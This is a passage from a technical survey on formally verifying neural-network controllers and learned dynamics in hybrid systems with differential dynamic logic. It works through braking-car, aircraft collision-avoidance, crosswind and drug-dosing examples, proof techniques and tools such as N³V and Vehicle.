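| Logic | Covers | Leaves out | Stated reason |
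|---|---|---|---|
| dL | differential equations, `x := *`, α* | neither repetition nor learned equations | – |
| While-language of Neves and colleagues | timed differential equations, random sampling, `while` | free choice, `x := *`, α* | simplicity, to focus on the core of the subject |
| Quantitative linear logic of Capucci and colleagues | propositional specifications as training losses | programs, differential equations | the introduction gives none |
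| *Łukasiewicz Logic with Actions for Neural Networks training* | the training process of a network | full equational reasoning | formal proofs are complex |
| Starting logic of Teuber and colleagues | arithmetic and assignments | tests, choice, α* | a general construction adds them later |

### Learned equations: writing them and proving something about them

A learned equation can usually be written in dL, but difficulties arise at the end of the proof, when the axioms have removed all programs and left a formula about real numbers. Tarski's procedure can decide this formula if it contains only polynomials.

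Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for an input z. Polynomials can handle such a unit by cases. Suppose a fit to braking data finds extra resistance above 15 metres per second, so that v′ = −b − c·max(0, v − 15) with c ≥ 0. As a hybrid program this is

```
( { x′ = v, v′ = −b              &  0 ≤ v ≤ 15 }
  ∪
  { x′ = v, v′ = −b − c(v − 15)  &  v ≥ 15 } )*
```

This way of writing a learned equation already uses repetition, because the loop lets the motion pass between the two regions as often as necessary. To show that the braking condition v² ≤ 2b(m − x) is an invariant, one must prove 2v·v′ ≤ −2bv in each region, and both cases are easy polynomial inequalities. At low speed both sides equal −2bv. At high speed the left side is smaller by 2cv(v − 15), which is nonnegative.

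Each unit may be on or off, so n units can give up to 2ⁿ cases. With 50 units that is about 10¹⁵ cases, and a prover that checked a million per second would need around 36 years. Encoding the whole network as one formula does not help much, because it adds a variable for each unit, and the computation needed for quantifier elimination rises steeply with the number of variables.

These are worst cases. If a network has one hidden layer and reads only position and speed, each unit switches on or off along a straight line in the plane of those two quantities. With 50 units, the lines divide the plane into at most 1,276 regions, each with one on/off combination. A solver still has to rule out all the other combinations, and further layers can create many more regions. In 2024, Teuber and colleagues verified properties of neural controllers with up to 270 ReLU units, which have more than 10⁸¹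 combinations. However, those networks issued commands and did not appear on the right-hand side of a differential equation.

**Smooth networks.** Units that apply tanh or the sigmoid function σ have no polynomial pieces. dL can still express them in an extension with Noetherian functions. To define these, one starts from a list of smooth functions (real analytic ones, to be exact) whose derivatives are all polynomials in the variables and in the functions on the list. A Noetherian function is any polynomial in functions from such a list. Both tanh and σ qualify:

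```
tanh′(z) = 1 − tanh(z)²          σ′(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z))
```

Derivatives of Noetherian functions are therefore also Noetherian, so one can still form the derivatives that the rule for differential invariants requires. Teuber and colleagues classify the exponential function, arctangent and most common activation functions as Noetherian too.

The car shows how far this goes. Let the learned resistance be c·tanh(v) with c ≥ 0, so that v′ = −b − c·tanh(v), and write w for tanh(v). Then the motion satisfies

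```
x′ = v,   v′ = −b − cw,   w′ = −(1 − w²)(b + cw)
```

Every right-hand side is now a polynomial. The braking condition is an invariant if −2bv − 2cvw ≤ −2bv, or equivalently cvw ≥ 0. This holds because tanh(v) ≥ 0 whenever v ≥ 0.

That proof works because a person knows the sign of tanh. A network with 20 units gives instead

```
v′ = f(x, v) = w₁·tanh(p₁x + q₁v + r₁) + … + w₂₀·tanh(p₂₀x + q₂₀v + r₂₀)
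```

with positive and negative weights. The braking condition now requires f(x, v) ≤ −b at every position and positive speed that the proof covers, or in other words that the learned car never brakes more weakly than b. No single sign settles this, because some terms push the sum up and others push it down. Tarski's procedure doesn't apply either.

Teuber and colleagues (2024) list the safety question for neural controllers as decidable when the network is piecewise polynomial, but they make no such claim for the wider Noetherian class. *Directed Neuro-Symbolic Stochastic Execution for Verification of Distributed Parallel AI Programs* (2026) describes tanh and softmax terms as undecidable for the standard theories of SMT solvers, which check logical formulas about numbers and other data. Its method sends the linear constraints to such a solver and handles the rest by randomized search, which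 can find a violation but can't prove that none exists. Without a general procedure, a prover can still settle some formulas with tanh, as the example with one unit shows, but it can't guarantee an answer for every formula.

Even with a perfect procedure for the arithmetic, someone would still have to find the invariant. The condition v² ≤ 2b(m − x) came from the formula for the stopping distance. If the network predicts weaker braking on some stretch of road, this condition may fail there. The right replacement would use the learned stopping distance, but we cannot read a formula for that distance from the network's weights.

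Mitsch, in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, gives a practical reason for keeping a network out of the model. He considers a loop in which a network computes a command u from the state x, and the system then moves for at most T seconds. Including the network verbatim, he writes, typically makes safety analysis over infinite time infeasible. This is because the induction rule requires a proof of J → [α]J for every state that satisfies J, and that formula would contain every weight of the network.

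Mitsch replaces the network by a control envelope of the form

```
⋃ᵢ ( ?Pᵢ(x); u := *; ?Qᵢ(x, u) )
```

which means that in region Pᵢ any command satisfying Qᵢ is allowed. For the car, one branch always permits u = −b. Another applies where the test S holds and permits any u between −b and A. The theorem prover handles this short program inside the loop, and a separate tool checks that the network's commands stay within it.

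The 2024 work by Teuber and colleagues supports the view that the obstacle is reasoning about the network, not writing it down. For every feed-forward network with piecewise Noetherian activations, they define a hybrid program that computes exactly the same outputs. They use this program to define the network's safety precisely, but verify the network outside dL because numerical reasoning about networks of realistic size is far beyond the intended purpose of dL's calculus. A learned equation of motion has no command to constrain, so the corresponding step is to replace it with a looser equation.

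### What repetition requires

If a program has no loops, proving a property of it requires creativity only for the differential equations, because axioms remove the other constructs one by one. A loop also requires an invariant, and the induction rule can be applied with any candidate but does not provide a way to find one.

Combining repetition, α*, with random choices can leave the probability of an outcome undefined. Suppose a program tosses a fair coin any number of times, and we want the probability that the last toss is heads. If someone stops the program at the first head, the probability of having reached a head within n tosses is 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, which approaches 1 as n grows. If they stop at the first tail, the probability of ending on heads is zero. The logic must therefore specify who chooses when to stop, whether they can see the results so far, and whether we want the highest or the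 lowest probability. Even then, the answer may be a limit that no fixed number of tosses attains. In the language of Neves and colleagues, the condition of the `while` loop determines when to stop, so this problem does not arise.

Unbounded repetition can also make a guarantee worthless. If each control cycle independently has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a collision, the chance of a collision in an hour of 36,000 cycles is about 0.0036 percent. As the number of cycles grows without limit, that probability approaches 1, however small the chance per cycle.

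Quantitative linear logic has a related difficulty with repetition because of how it defines "and". Capucci and colleagues give formulas values from 0 to infinity, where larger means truer. The usual choice for "and" would be the smaller of the two values, but then changing the larger value during training doesn't affect the result, so the network gets no signal to improve that half of the specification.

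Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, cite a theorem by Varnai and Dimarogonas about this trade-off. No operation on real numbers can respond smoothly to both of its inputs, be associative, and also satisfy "a and a equals a". Quantitative linear logic gives up the last property and defines

```
a ∧ b  =  (a⁻ᵖ + b⁻ᵖ)^(−1/p)
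```

where a larger p brings the result closer to the minimum.

The choice helps in training. Flinkow and colleagues trained image classifiers with several such logics and then tested them with the network verifier Marabou. One constraint allowed a classifier to confuse items of clothing or footwear only within the same broad category. Marabou verified this constraint for 97.4 percent of test images after training with quantitative linear logic, compared with 31.0 percent after training with DL2, an earlier logic for the same purpose. For robustness to small changes in images of handwritten digits, quantitative linear logic averaged 46.0 percent, though with a spread of 23.2 percentage points, and no competing logic averaged more than 10.4 percent. Both constraints concern a network in isolation, so a logic without programs can express them.

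A loop would put the definition of "and" under strain. Safety after any number of passes amounts to an endless conjunction:

```
φ  ∧  [α]φ  ∧  [α][α]φ  ∧  …
```

If each of n members has the value a, the formula above gives the conjunction the value a·n^(−1/p), which tends to 0, or false, as n grows. With p = 1, an hour of 36,000 equally safe decisions would have 1/36,000 of the value of a single decision. A designer could use the minimum for loops alone, but would then lose the training signal again. Capucci and colleagues do not give this problem as their reason for stopping at propositional formulas, but anyone who extends the logic to programs with loops will have to deal with it.

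### How to add repetition later

In *Heterogeneous Dynamic Logic*, Teuber and colleagues show that a designer can add repetition later without redoing earlier work. Their construction, called lifting, extends an existing logic with new kinds of programs and sound proof rules for them.

The starting point is what they call a dynamic theory. It consists of variables, basic formulas and basic programs, where each program is a set of pairs of starting and ending states, as in dL. A basic program can be an assignment, a Java method or a differential equation, and lifting does not look inside it. The theory has to satisfy six conditions, which amount to three requirements:

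- One can change some variables in a state without affecting the others.
- Each basic formula or program depends on only finitely many variables.
- The behaviour of a program depends only on the values of variables, not on any hidden difference between two states.

These are weak requirements. Teuber and colleagues prove that dL meets them, and so does a small arithmetic logic whose only programs are assignments.

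The first extension adds nondeterministic assignment, `x := *`. It relates any two states that agree on every variable except possibly x, so dL's axiom for it is sound here too. On its own it adds no expressive power, since a quantifier over x could replace it, but it can add power inside a loop, where the program may choose a new value on every pass.

The second lift adds tests, sequence, choice and repetition, in any combination. It defines α* from the basic programs in stages:

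```
α⁰   = do nothing
αⁿ⁺¹ = α; αⁿ
α*   = all runs of α⁰, α¹, α², …
```

The unwinding axiom and the induction rule are sound for this definition whatever α does, because their soundness proofs do not depend on the details of α. After each lift, the new logic still satisfies the six conditions, so it can be lifted again. Every formula proved in the old logic remains proved in the new one, so existing provers stay useful. Teuber and colleagues checked the soundness of the proof rules in the proof assistant Isabelle.

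The rule for proving that a loop can reach a goal relies on counting down, but some theories have no numbers. The rule therefore applies only if the theory can express that a counter is positive, that two counters are equal, and that one counter is larger than another by 1. A theory that lacks these formulas can be combined with one that has them.

**A loop over integers.** Take the small arithmetic logic over the integers and apply both lifts. It can then express the following claim, in which the program adds up the numbers from 0 to n:

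```
1 ≤ n  →  [ x := 0; i := 0;
            ( ?(i ≤ n); x := x + i; i := i + 1 )*;
            ?¬(i ≤ n) ]  2x ≤ n(n + 1)
```

The tests turn the free repetition into an ordinary `while` loop, since a pass can begin only if i ≤ n and the program can finish only if i > n. For n = 4, the loop computes x = 10, and indeed 2·10 = 4·5.

Neither the program nor the lifted rules provide the invariant. One that works is

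```
2x + i = i²   ∧   i ≤ n + 1
```

The loop invariant is 2x + i = i² and i ≤ n + 1. It holds at the start, when x and i are both 0. Each pass replaces x with x + i and i with i + 1, which increases both sides of the equation by 2i + 1, so the equation still holds. The inequality still holds because a pass begins only when i ≤ n. When the loop ends, i must be n + 1, so 2x = (n + 1)² − (n + 1) = n(n + 1). These steps are routine once someone has thought of the equation 2x + i = i².

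**Completeness.** Lifting would be of limited use if it produced true formulas that the new rules could not prove. Teuber and colleagues therefore prove relative completeness, as Platzer did for dL, but here the extra axioms are all valid formulas without programs. They prove such results both for lifting and for combining two logics. For a combination they assume that

- each logic is already complete in this sense,
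- each program changes only finitely many variables,
- a formula without programs can describe exactly how a program's starting and ending values are related,
- a single value can encode a finite sequence of values,
- the two logics can compare integers with each other.

The encoding of sequences matters for the loop α*. A formula that describes a loop without using a program must state that there is a list of intermediate states, of some length, in which each state leads to the next. Because the length is unknown, the formula cannot have a separate variable for each state, but it can have one variable that encodes the whole list. The last assumption makes it possible to count the same passes through the loop in both logics.

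### A loop around software and motion

The main example in *Heterogeneous Dynamic Logic* is a car approaching a stop sign, with its controller written in Java. The prover KeY can verify Java code, including integer overflow and objects in memory, but not motion. KeYmaera X can verify motion, but its variables are real numbers. An engineer could translate the controller into a hybrid program by hand, but might lose the software details that could cause a failure.

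An older way of combining logics, called fibring, would allow formulas such as `[ctrl][env]φ`, meaning that φ holds after the Java controller runs once and the car then moves once. It cannot place a loop around both. The combined logic can, because the lifts apply to it as to any other dynamic theory. With the Java variables renamed for readability, the program is

```
( ctrl;
  a := *; ?(acc = 100a);
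  t := 0; { x′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1  &  t ≤ T };
  p := *; w := *;
  ?(p is 100(s − x) rounded  ∧  w is 100v rounded) )*
```

Here acc, p and w are Java integers for acceleration, distance and speed, and s is the position of the stop sign. If x is measured in metres, Java uses centimetres. Nondeterministic assignments transfer values between Java's integers and the real variables. The real variable a takes an arbitrary value, and then a test keeps only the value that matches Java's command. The distance and speed return to Java in the same way, with rounding. Before deciding whether to brake, the controller adds 1 to its speed and subtracts 1 from its distance, which more than covers the rounding error of at most half a unit.

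Teuber and colleagues proved that x ≤ s holds after any number of passes. They verified the controller in KeY and the motion in KeYmaera X, and joined the two results with the lifted induction rule. This proof also needed an invariant, which the researchers supplied themselves. Its physical core is the familiar braking condition x + v²/(2B) ≤ s, where B is the braking rate. The remaining parts state what the Java code assumes about its memory and how its integers correspond to the real quantities.

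A designer could also start with learned equations and use the same method. The first logic could have only one kind of program, which follows x′ = f(x) for at most T seconds, where f is a network. Such a program uses finitely many variables and should satisfy the six conditions, so lifting would add choices, tests and loops. But Teuber and colleagues require the designer of each logic to provide a way of proving statements about its basic programs. The induction rule would reduce proving the whole system safe to proving J → [x′ = f(x)]J and the corresponding goals for the controller. The designer would still have to find the invariant J and prove that the learned equation preserves it.

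The completeness theorem might not carry over either. It requires a formula without programs that exactly relates the start of each motion to its end. Polynomial arithmetic has no such formula even for v′ = −kv, whose solutions are exponential.

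## When the controller is learned but the physics is known

When an engineer has written down the equations of motion and a network only chooses the commands, the network can stay out of the proof about motion. The engineer proves that a whole class of controllers is safe, then shows that the network belongs to that class. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, write the two claims as

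```
ψ(N)    ∧    ∀f. ( ψ(f) → Φ(W(S(f))) )
```

Here N is the network, S the ordinary software around it, W the model of the physical world, and Φ the safety property of the whole system. The condition ψ relates a controller's inputs to its outputs. The claim on the left involves only the trained network, not the physics. The claim on the right covers every function f that satisfies ψ, so its proof uses no other facts about the network. Together they imply that the system is safe when N is the controller.

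For the braking car, ψ can look like this:

```
J(x, v)     ≡   v ≥ 0  ∧  v² ≤ 2b(m − x)

E(x, v, a)  ≡   −b ≤ a ≤ A  ∧
                (  v + aT ≥ 0  ∧  x + vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b) ≤ m
                ∨  v + aT < 0  ∧  v² ≤ −2a(m − x)  )

ψ(f)        ≡   for all x and v:   J(x, v) → E(x, v, f(x, v))
```

E describes the permitted accelerations. Its first case is the test S from the car's program, with the chosen acceleration a in place of A. The second case covers a car that stops before the T seconds are over, because the first formula would wrongly include backward motion after the stop. For example, at 1 metre per second, with b = 5 and T = 0.5, a car that brakes at only 4 metres per second squared covers 0.125 metres before it stops, but the first formula gives 0.1.

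With A = 2, a speed of 20 metres per second and 50 metres of free road, ψ requires the network to output an acceleration between −5 and 0. With 40 metres left, the output must be exactly −5. A network can meet this requirement if a final step clips its output to the range from −b to A.

The proof that every such controller is safe uses J as the loop invariant. If J holds before a decision, ψ guarantees a command in E, and the dL proof shows that J still holds after that command and up to T seconds of motion. The proof treats the command as an arbitrary value satisfying E, so the induction doesn't involve the network's weights. The network verifier only has to check a single decision from an arbitrary state in J. Since every decision starts in such a state, that check covers a drive of any length. By contrast, a tool that follows the network and the car forward in time must carry its approximation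 errors from each decision to the next.

### From a control envelope to a question about the network

Teuber and colleagues turned this idea into a general procedure called VerSAILLE. It starts from a control envelope already proved safe in dL, often in published research on the system. Software can also search for an envelope. *CESAR* (2023) expresses the solutions in differential game logic, with the controller and its environment as the two players. *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (2025) uses the same logic and can let the environment decide how long the motion lasts, which models a controller that reacts late.

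The next step turns the envelope, which is a program, into a formula. A method called ModelPlex does this automatically. Its formula ζ relates the values before a decision to the values after it, and for the car it must satisfy

```
ζ  →  ⟨ctrl⟩ a = a⁺
```

where a⁺ is the new acceleration. If ζ is true, the envelope has some run that chooses a⁺. Engineers usually evaluate such formulas while a system operates, but VerSAILLE checks this one in advance for all states in the invariant.

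It does so by asking a network verifier to look for a violation, that is, a state in which J holds and the network's command makes ζ false:

```
J(x, v)  ∧  a⁺ = f(x, v)  ∧  ¬ζ
```

Teuber and colleagues prove that if a sound verifier shows that no such state exists, the original safety theorem still holds when the network replaces the envelope. The hybrid program that represents the network picks an arbitrary a⁺, tests that it equals the network's output, and assigns it to a. This program refines the envelope, so the induction above applies.

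A network may behave arbitrarily on inputs outside its training range. VerSAILLE therefore lets the user limit each variable to a range by adding a test after each stretch of motion. The theorem then covers only runs that stay within these ranges.

### Checking a nonlinear condition

Most network verifiers accept only linear conditions in a fixed logical form, but the car's condition contains v² and several nested cases. Teuber and colleagues therefore developed Mosaic, an algorithm that breaks such a verification problem into pieces that existing verifiers can handle.

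Mosaic first bounds each curve by straight lines. For speeds from 0 to 50, for example, v² is at most 2,500, so a free distance of 2,500/(2b) is enough to stop. It then divides the inputs into regions, each with its own linear query, and passes the queries to an ordinary verifier. In the largest of the aircraft problems, Mosaic produced about 19,000 queries, while simply expanding the condition could have produced 39 trillion combinations of linear constraints.

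A violation that the verifier finds may be an artefact of the straight-line bounds. A ReLU network computes a single affine function (a linear function plus a constant) in any region where none of its units switches on or off. Mosaic replaces the network with this function in the region around the suspected violation, then uses an SMT solver to check whether the exact condition fails there. The solver's formula has variables for the network's inputs, of which a car controller may have two, but not for its units. The worst-case running time is still doubly exponential in the number of inputs, but only exponential in the number of units. On bounded ranges, Mosaic always ends with either a proof or a genuine counterexample.

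### Networks that passed and networks that failed

Teuber and colleagues implemented Mosaic in a tool called N³V and tried it on cruise control, aircraft collision avoidance and Zeppelin steering.

In the cruise control example, a car approaches another that drives at constant speed. Reinforcement learning produced one network with two layers of 64 ReLU units and another with four layers. About 3 percent of the larger network's inputs led to unsafe commands, and a simulated drive through one of the unsafe regions ended in a crash.

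The researchers then trained the larger network further, starting about 13 percent of the training runs inside the regions N³V found. After two rounds, the only remaining unsafe inputs had distances of at most 0.08 and relative speeds between −2 and 0.1, where an emergency brake could take over. N³V verified the rest of the range in 70 to 277 seconds, depending on how it approximated the curves. The dL proof didn't have to change after retraining.

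For comparison, they ran four tools that analyse the network and the motion together on 0.009 percent of the same states. One proved safety for 0.1 seconds of driving after 711 seconds of computation, and the other three reached no result. The study set both maximum acceleration and maximum braking to 100. If the units are metres and seconds, that is about ten times the acceleration due to gravity, so the experiment is better evidence for the method than for the safety of a real cruise control.

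The aircraft collision avoidance networks come from earlier research on ACAS X. They have six layers of 45 units and give the pilot one of nine advisories, such as "do not climb". The envelope comes from an earlier dL proof by Jeannin and colleagues. N³V checked the networks for an intruder in level flight, with 6 to 40 seconds left before a possible near-collision.

| Previous advisory | Result | Hours | Counterexample regions |
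|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 | – |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 | – |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 |
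| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 |

In one counterexample, the network changed its advisory from climb to descend, and a near-collision followed six seconds later. The table gives the times for finding every unsafe region; finding the first counterexample took between about two minutes and an hour and a half.

The two "safe" results have a narrow scope. They exclude the "clear of conflict" advisory, and the researchers found counterexamples for the same two previous advisories when they searched some of the cases with a climbing or descending intruder. The "do not climb" result also needed the exact check in Mosaic, because the straight-line bounds alone had produced false alarms.

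A neural network learned to steer a zeppelin around obstacles in turbulent wind. After 1.4 million training steps, it flew for 30,000 test steps without a crash, and the researchers expected it to be safe or nearly so. But N³V found potentially unsafe commands in large parts of the input space. The test drew turbulence uniformly at random, and the dangerous sequences of gusts were so rare that none occurred.

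### Joining both halves in one theorem prover

In these case studies, KeYmaera X can check the proof about motion and N³V checks the network, but the theorem connecting their results is proved on paper. No program checks that the condition they share means the same thing in both tools. Daggitt and Komendantskaya's group, which includes Teuber, gives this as its reason for connecting the results by machine.

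They write ψ in Vehicle, a language that Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (*Vehicle*, 2025) designed so that ψ has to be written only once. Its compiler turns that text into a loss for training, queries for the network verifier Marabou, and definitions for a theorem prover. Vehicle also handles what Daggitt and colleagues call the embedding gap, the mismatch between the units an engineer thinks in, such as metres, and the rescaled numbers a network usually receives. In their car example, the program maps positions between −4 and 4 metres to values between 0 and 1, so a limit of 3.25 metres becomes 0.90625 in the Marabou query. The engineer never has to write or read that number.

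Daggitt and colleagues (2026) export specifications to four general-purpose provers: Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. In each, the network appears as a function with unknown contents, and ψ as an axiom or assumption about it. Vehicle records Marabou's result with a fingerprint of the network file. The Agda and Rocq versions can use this record to detect that someone has changed the network without verifying it again. The Isabelle/HOL and Imandra versions don't yet do this.

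### A car in a crosswind

The example that Daggitt and colleagues prove in all four systems is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide. A crosswind pushes it sideways, and its sensor is inaccurate. Let w be the wind speed, p the car's distance from the centre line, v its sideways velocity and s the sensor reading. In each step, with ⁺ marking the new values,

```
w⁺ = w + δ              |δ| ≤ 1
p⁺ = p + v + w⁺
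s⁺ = p⁺ + ε⁺            |ε⁺| ≤ 0.25
v⁺ = v + f(s⁺, s)
```

The network f reads the current and previous sensor values and returns a change in velocity. The car must stay on the road, so |p| ≤ 3 must always hold. The condition on the network is

```
ψ(f):   if |x₀| ≤ 3.25 and |x₁| ≤ 3.25,  then  |f(x₀, x₁) + 2x₀ − x₁| < 1.25
```

where x₀ is the current reading and x₁ the previous one.

The loop invariant is that the car is on the road, the sensor error ε = s − p is at most 0.25, and p + v + w, the position the car would reach next if the wind did not change, is within 2 metres of the centre. It holds for a car that starts on the centre line with no sideways velocity, no wind and an accurate reading.

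Suppose the invariant holds. The wind shifts by at most 1, so |p⁺| < 3 and the car stays on the road. The new reading is then within 3.25 metres of the centre, so ψ applies. It remains to show that the new predicted position is again within 2 metres. Since v + w⁺ = p⁺ − p,

```
p⁺ + v⁺ + w⁺  =  2p⁺ − p + f(s⁺, s)
              =  [ f(s⁺, s) + 2s⁺ − s ]  −  2ε⁺  +  ε
```

ψ implies that the absolute value of the bracket is less than 1.25. The sensor errors add at most 0.5 and 0.25, so the total is less than 2. The car therefore stays on the road forever with any network that satisfies ψ.

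The simple formula f(x₀, x₁) = x₁ − 2x₀ makes the bracket zero, so ψ requires the network's output to stay within 1.25 of that of a controller an engineer could have written by hand. Within that margin, the network can be trained for other goals. For example, after readings of 2 and then 2.5 metres, the formula gives −3, and the network may return anything between −4.25 and −1.75.

The wind speed in the model can grow by 1 in every step without limit, because the model also sets no limit on the car's sideways velocity. A real car in such wind would eventually leave the road. In 2025, Daggitt and colleagues called the example a toy, chosen because it fits in a paper.

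### A drug dose in continuous time

The 2026 paper also treats a device that administers the antibiotic vancomycin. A network reads the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and chooses a dose at regular intervals. Between doses, the concentration changes continuously. A standard model, which treats the body as a single volume V of blood, gives the concentration at time t after a dose D as

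```
C(D, t)  =  D·kₐ / (V(kₐ − kₑ)) · ( e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt) )
```

where kₐ and kₑ are the rates at which the body absorbs and eliminates the drug. The concentration rises to a peak at t* = ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ) and then falls. The condition ψ requires the current concentration plus the peak of the new dose to stay at or below a safe limit.

Daggitt and colleagues assume that doses are at least t* apart, so the drug from all earlier doses is already declining when the device gives a new one. From then on, the earlier doses contribute at most what they did at that moment, and the new dose contributes at most its peak, so ψ keeps the total below the limit. Induction over the number of doses extends this bound to treatment of any length.

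Marabou generally can't use the exact values of the exponentials at time t*, so the specification contains decimal bounds on them, which make ψ linear. Rocq proves separately that the bounds are correct. The Rocq proof has about 1,200 lines. To show that a network can satisfy ψ, the researchers trained one with layers of 128 and 64 units and verified it with Marabou. They believe theirs is the first proof in a general-purpose prover of unbounded safety for a continuous system with a neural controller.

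The exported file sets kₐ to 4.5, kₑ to 3.5, V to 10, the safe limit to 30 and the interval between doses to 2. With these values, each unit of the drug raises the concentration by at most about 0.0415, so a patient at 20 can receive about 240 units. Less than 1 percent of the peak concentration from a dose remains when the next dose is due, so these values hardly test how repeated doses build up. The Rocq proof also covers slower elimination.

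The command printed in the paper swaps the values of kₐ and kₑ, which is probably a misprint. If Marabou had actually checked the network with the swapped values, the network could exceed the true limit by more than a quarter. Vehicle stores the parameter values from the verification run and uses them for the export, which guards against such mismatches.

### What stands in the way of wider use

A network can fail ψ and still be safe. In the crosswind example, a controller that follows x₁ − 2x₀ exactly never lets the car drift more than 1.75 metres from the centre, so it never receives a reading above 2. A network that follows the formula up to 2 metres and returns nonsense beyond that would violate ψ but still keep the car on the road forever. The counterexample regions in the aircraft study also mark commands outside the envelope, not all of which necessarily lead to a collision. More networks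 would satisfy a less strict ψ, but the engineer would need a more precise invariant and a harder proof.

The computation needed to check the network also limits the method. The aircraft networks were the largest that Teuber and colleagues had verified, although related work on unbounded safety had not gone beyond 30 units. Verifiers that handle far larger networks usually check only small neighbourhoods of individual inputs, whereas ψ has to hold throughout the invariant.

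No available tool yet combines all these advantages. Vehicle can express nonlinear conditions, but Marabou can't check them, and the solvers that can don't yet support the format Vehicle needs. The braking car's ψ contains v², so an engineer would currently have to use N³V and connect the two proofs by hand. A proof that uses Vehicle also depends on both the compiler and Marabou's answer being correct. Both approaches verify a network that computes with real numbers, but the deployed network rounds its results, sometimes to as few as 4 bits.

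Finally, both halves of the proof depend on the hand-written equations. If these assume that full braking slows the car at 5 metres per second squared, the verified network can correctly start full braking at 20 metres per second, 40 metres from the obstacle. But if worn brakes deliver only 4 metres per second squared, the car hits the obstacle at almost 9 metres per second.

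## Replacing a learned equation by a known one with bounded error

To cover both the car with good brakes and the one with worn brakes, an engineer can keep the simple equation of motion, add an unknown error w to it, and prove safety for every error up to some size ε. In the car, v′ = a becomes

```
v′ = a + w,     |w| ≤ ε
```

This is also the main way to bring learned dynamics into a dL proof. Suppose a network N(x, v, a), fitted to driving data, predicts the car's acceleration from its position, speed and command. The proof needs only a number ε such that the real acceleration always lies within ε of the commanded one, not the network's formula. The model then includes the real car's behavior, so any property proved for every behavior the model allows also holds for the real car.

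The bound ε has to cover two errors. If the network's prediction is within ε₁ of the real acceleration, and the command a is within ε₂ of the prediction, then a is within ε₁ + ε₂ of the real acceleration. The prediction and the command are both formulas, and for a ReLU network a verifier such as Marabou can bound the difference between them, because |N(x, v, a) − a| ≤ ε₂ is a linear condition. No solver can work out ε₁ from the network's formula alone, because ε₁ also depends on how the physical machine behaves.

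Engineers used disturbances in dL proofs long before they needed to replace learned dynamics. Platzer and Quesel (2009) showed in *European Train Control System* that a protocol for keeping trains apart remains correct when disturbances affect the trains' motion. They also considered inaccuracies in the model itself, such as the difference between an ideal train and one whose speed a real controller regulates.

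One could instead keep the equation unchanged and tighten the safety property, for example by requiring the simplified car to stop a few metres early. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes both options for simplified models in general. Tightening the property requires a bound on how far apart the two cars' positions can drift, and that distance grows with time. Including the error in the equation requires only a bound on the difference in acceleration.

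### Writing the disturbance in dL

The easiest encoding uses only constructs that the car's program already has:

```
w := *;  ?(−ε ≤ w ≤ ε);
{ x′ = v, v′ = a + w, t′ = 1  &  v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ T }
```

A differential equation changes only the variables whose derivatives it lists, so w keeps its value until the motion ends. In this model, the error can therefore differ between control cycles but stays constant within each one. A learned model's error does change within a cycle, because it depends on the speed, which also changes.

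For some systems, a bound proved for a constant error fails when the error can change over time. Take a mass on a frictionless spring, with x′ = y and y′ = −x + w, where w is the error and |w| ≤ ε. The mass starts at rest at x = 0. If w is constant, the mass swings between 0 and 2w, so it never gets farther than 2ε from its starting point. But if w switches between ε and −ε each time the mass comes to rest, the mass reaches 2ε on the first swing, −4ε on the second, 6ε on the third, and so on without limit.

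To let the error vary, one can replace the equation for v by a **differential inequality**:

```
{ x′ = v,  a − ε ≤ v′ ≤ a + ε,  t′ = 1  &  v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ T }
```

A **differential-algebraic constraint** expresses the same motion with a quantifier, as "at every instant there is some w with |w| ≤ ε and v′ = a + w". This form is more flexible because the same w can appear in several equations. For example, a single w could represent a gust that both pushes a drone sideways and tilts it. Platzer's survey lists differential-algebraic systems among the extensions that logicians can make by adding rules to the calculus while keeping the old ones.

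Both forms work for the box but not for the diamond, because a diamond formula is true even if only a helpful error leads to the goal. If the engine could accelerate the car at most 0.5 metres per second squared and ε were 1, the formula "some run reaches the destination" would still be true, although an error of −1 could keep the real car from moving. A proof of arrival therefore has to let the controller choose a and an opponent choose w. When the opponent can change w continuously during the motion, this is a differential game. *Differential Hybrid Games* (2015) combines such games with the discrete choices of hybrid systems.

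### The braking car with an error of 1 m/s²

With the differential inequality, the car's program, its invariant and its test for accelerating are

```
car_ε ≡ ( ( a := −b  ∪  (?S_ε; a := A) );
          t := 0;
          { x′ = v, a − ε ≤ v′ ≤ a + ε, t′ = 1  &  v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ T } )*

J_ε   ≡  v² ≤ 2(b − ε)(m − x)

S_ε   ≡  x + vT + (A + ε)T²/2 + (v + (A + ε)T)²/(2(b − ε)) ≤ m
```

The commands are still −b and A. The invariant and the test use the worst case for both, so b − ε replaces b and A + ε replaces A. The proof requires ε < b.

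While the car brakes, v′ is at most −(b − ε). The differential-invariant argument for the car with air drag therefore works here too, with b − ε in place of b. The argument uses only the upper limit on v′ at each instant, so the error may vary in any way over time.

**Accelerating.** The solution axiom no longer applies, since the motion has no single solution. Two differential cuts take its place. Let x₀ and v₀ be the position and speed at the start of the motion. From v′ ≤ A + ε follows the first cut, and from the first cut and x′ = v follows the second:

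```
v  ≤  v₀ + (A + ε)t
x  ≤  x₀ + v₀t + (A + ε)t²/2
```

These bounds are largest at t = T. Substituting their values at T into x + v²/(2(b − ε)) gives the left side of S_ε, which the test ensures is at most m. So J_ε holds after every pass, and the car never moves beyond the obstacle.

The price is distance. At 20 metres per second, with b = 5, A = 2 and T = 0.1, the car needs this much free road:

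| Error bound ε (m/s²) | Guaranteed braking (m/s²) | To stop (m) | To be allowed to accelerate (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 40 | 42.81 |
| 0.17 | 4.83 | 41.41 | 44.32 |
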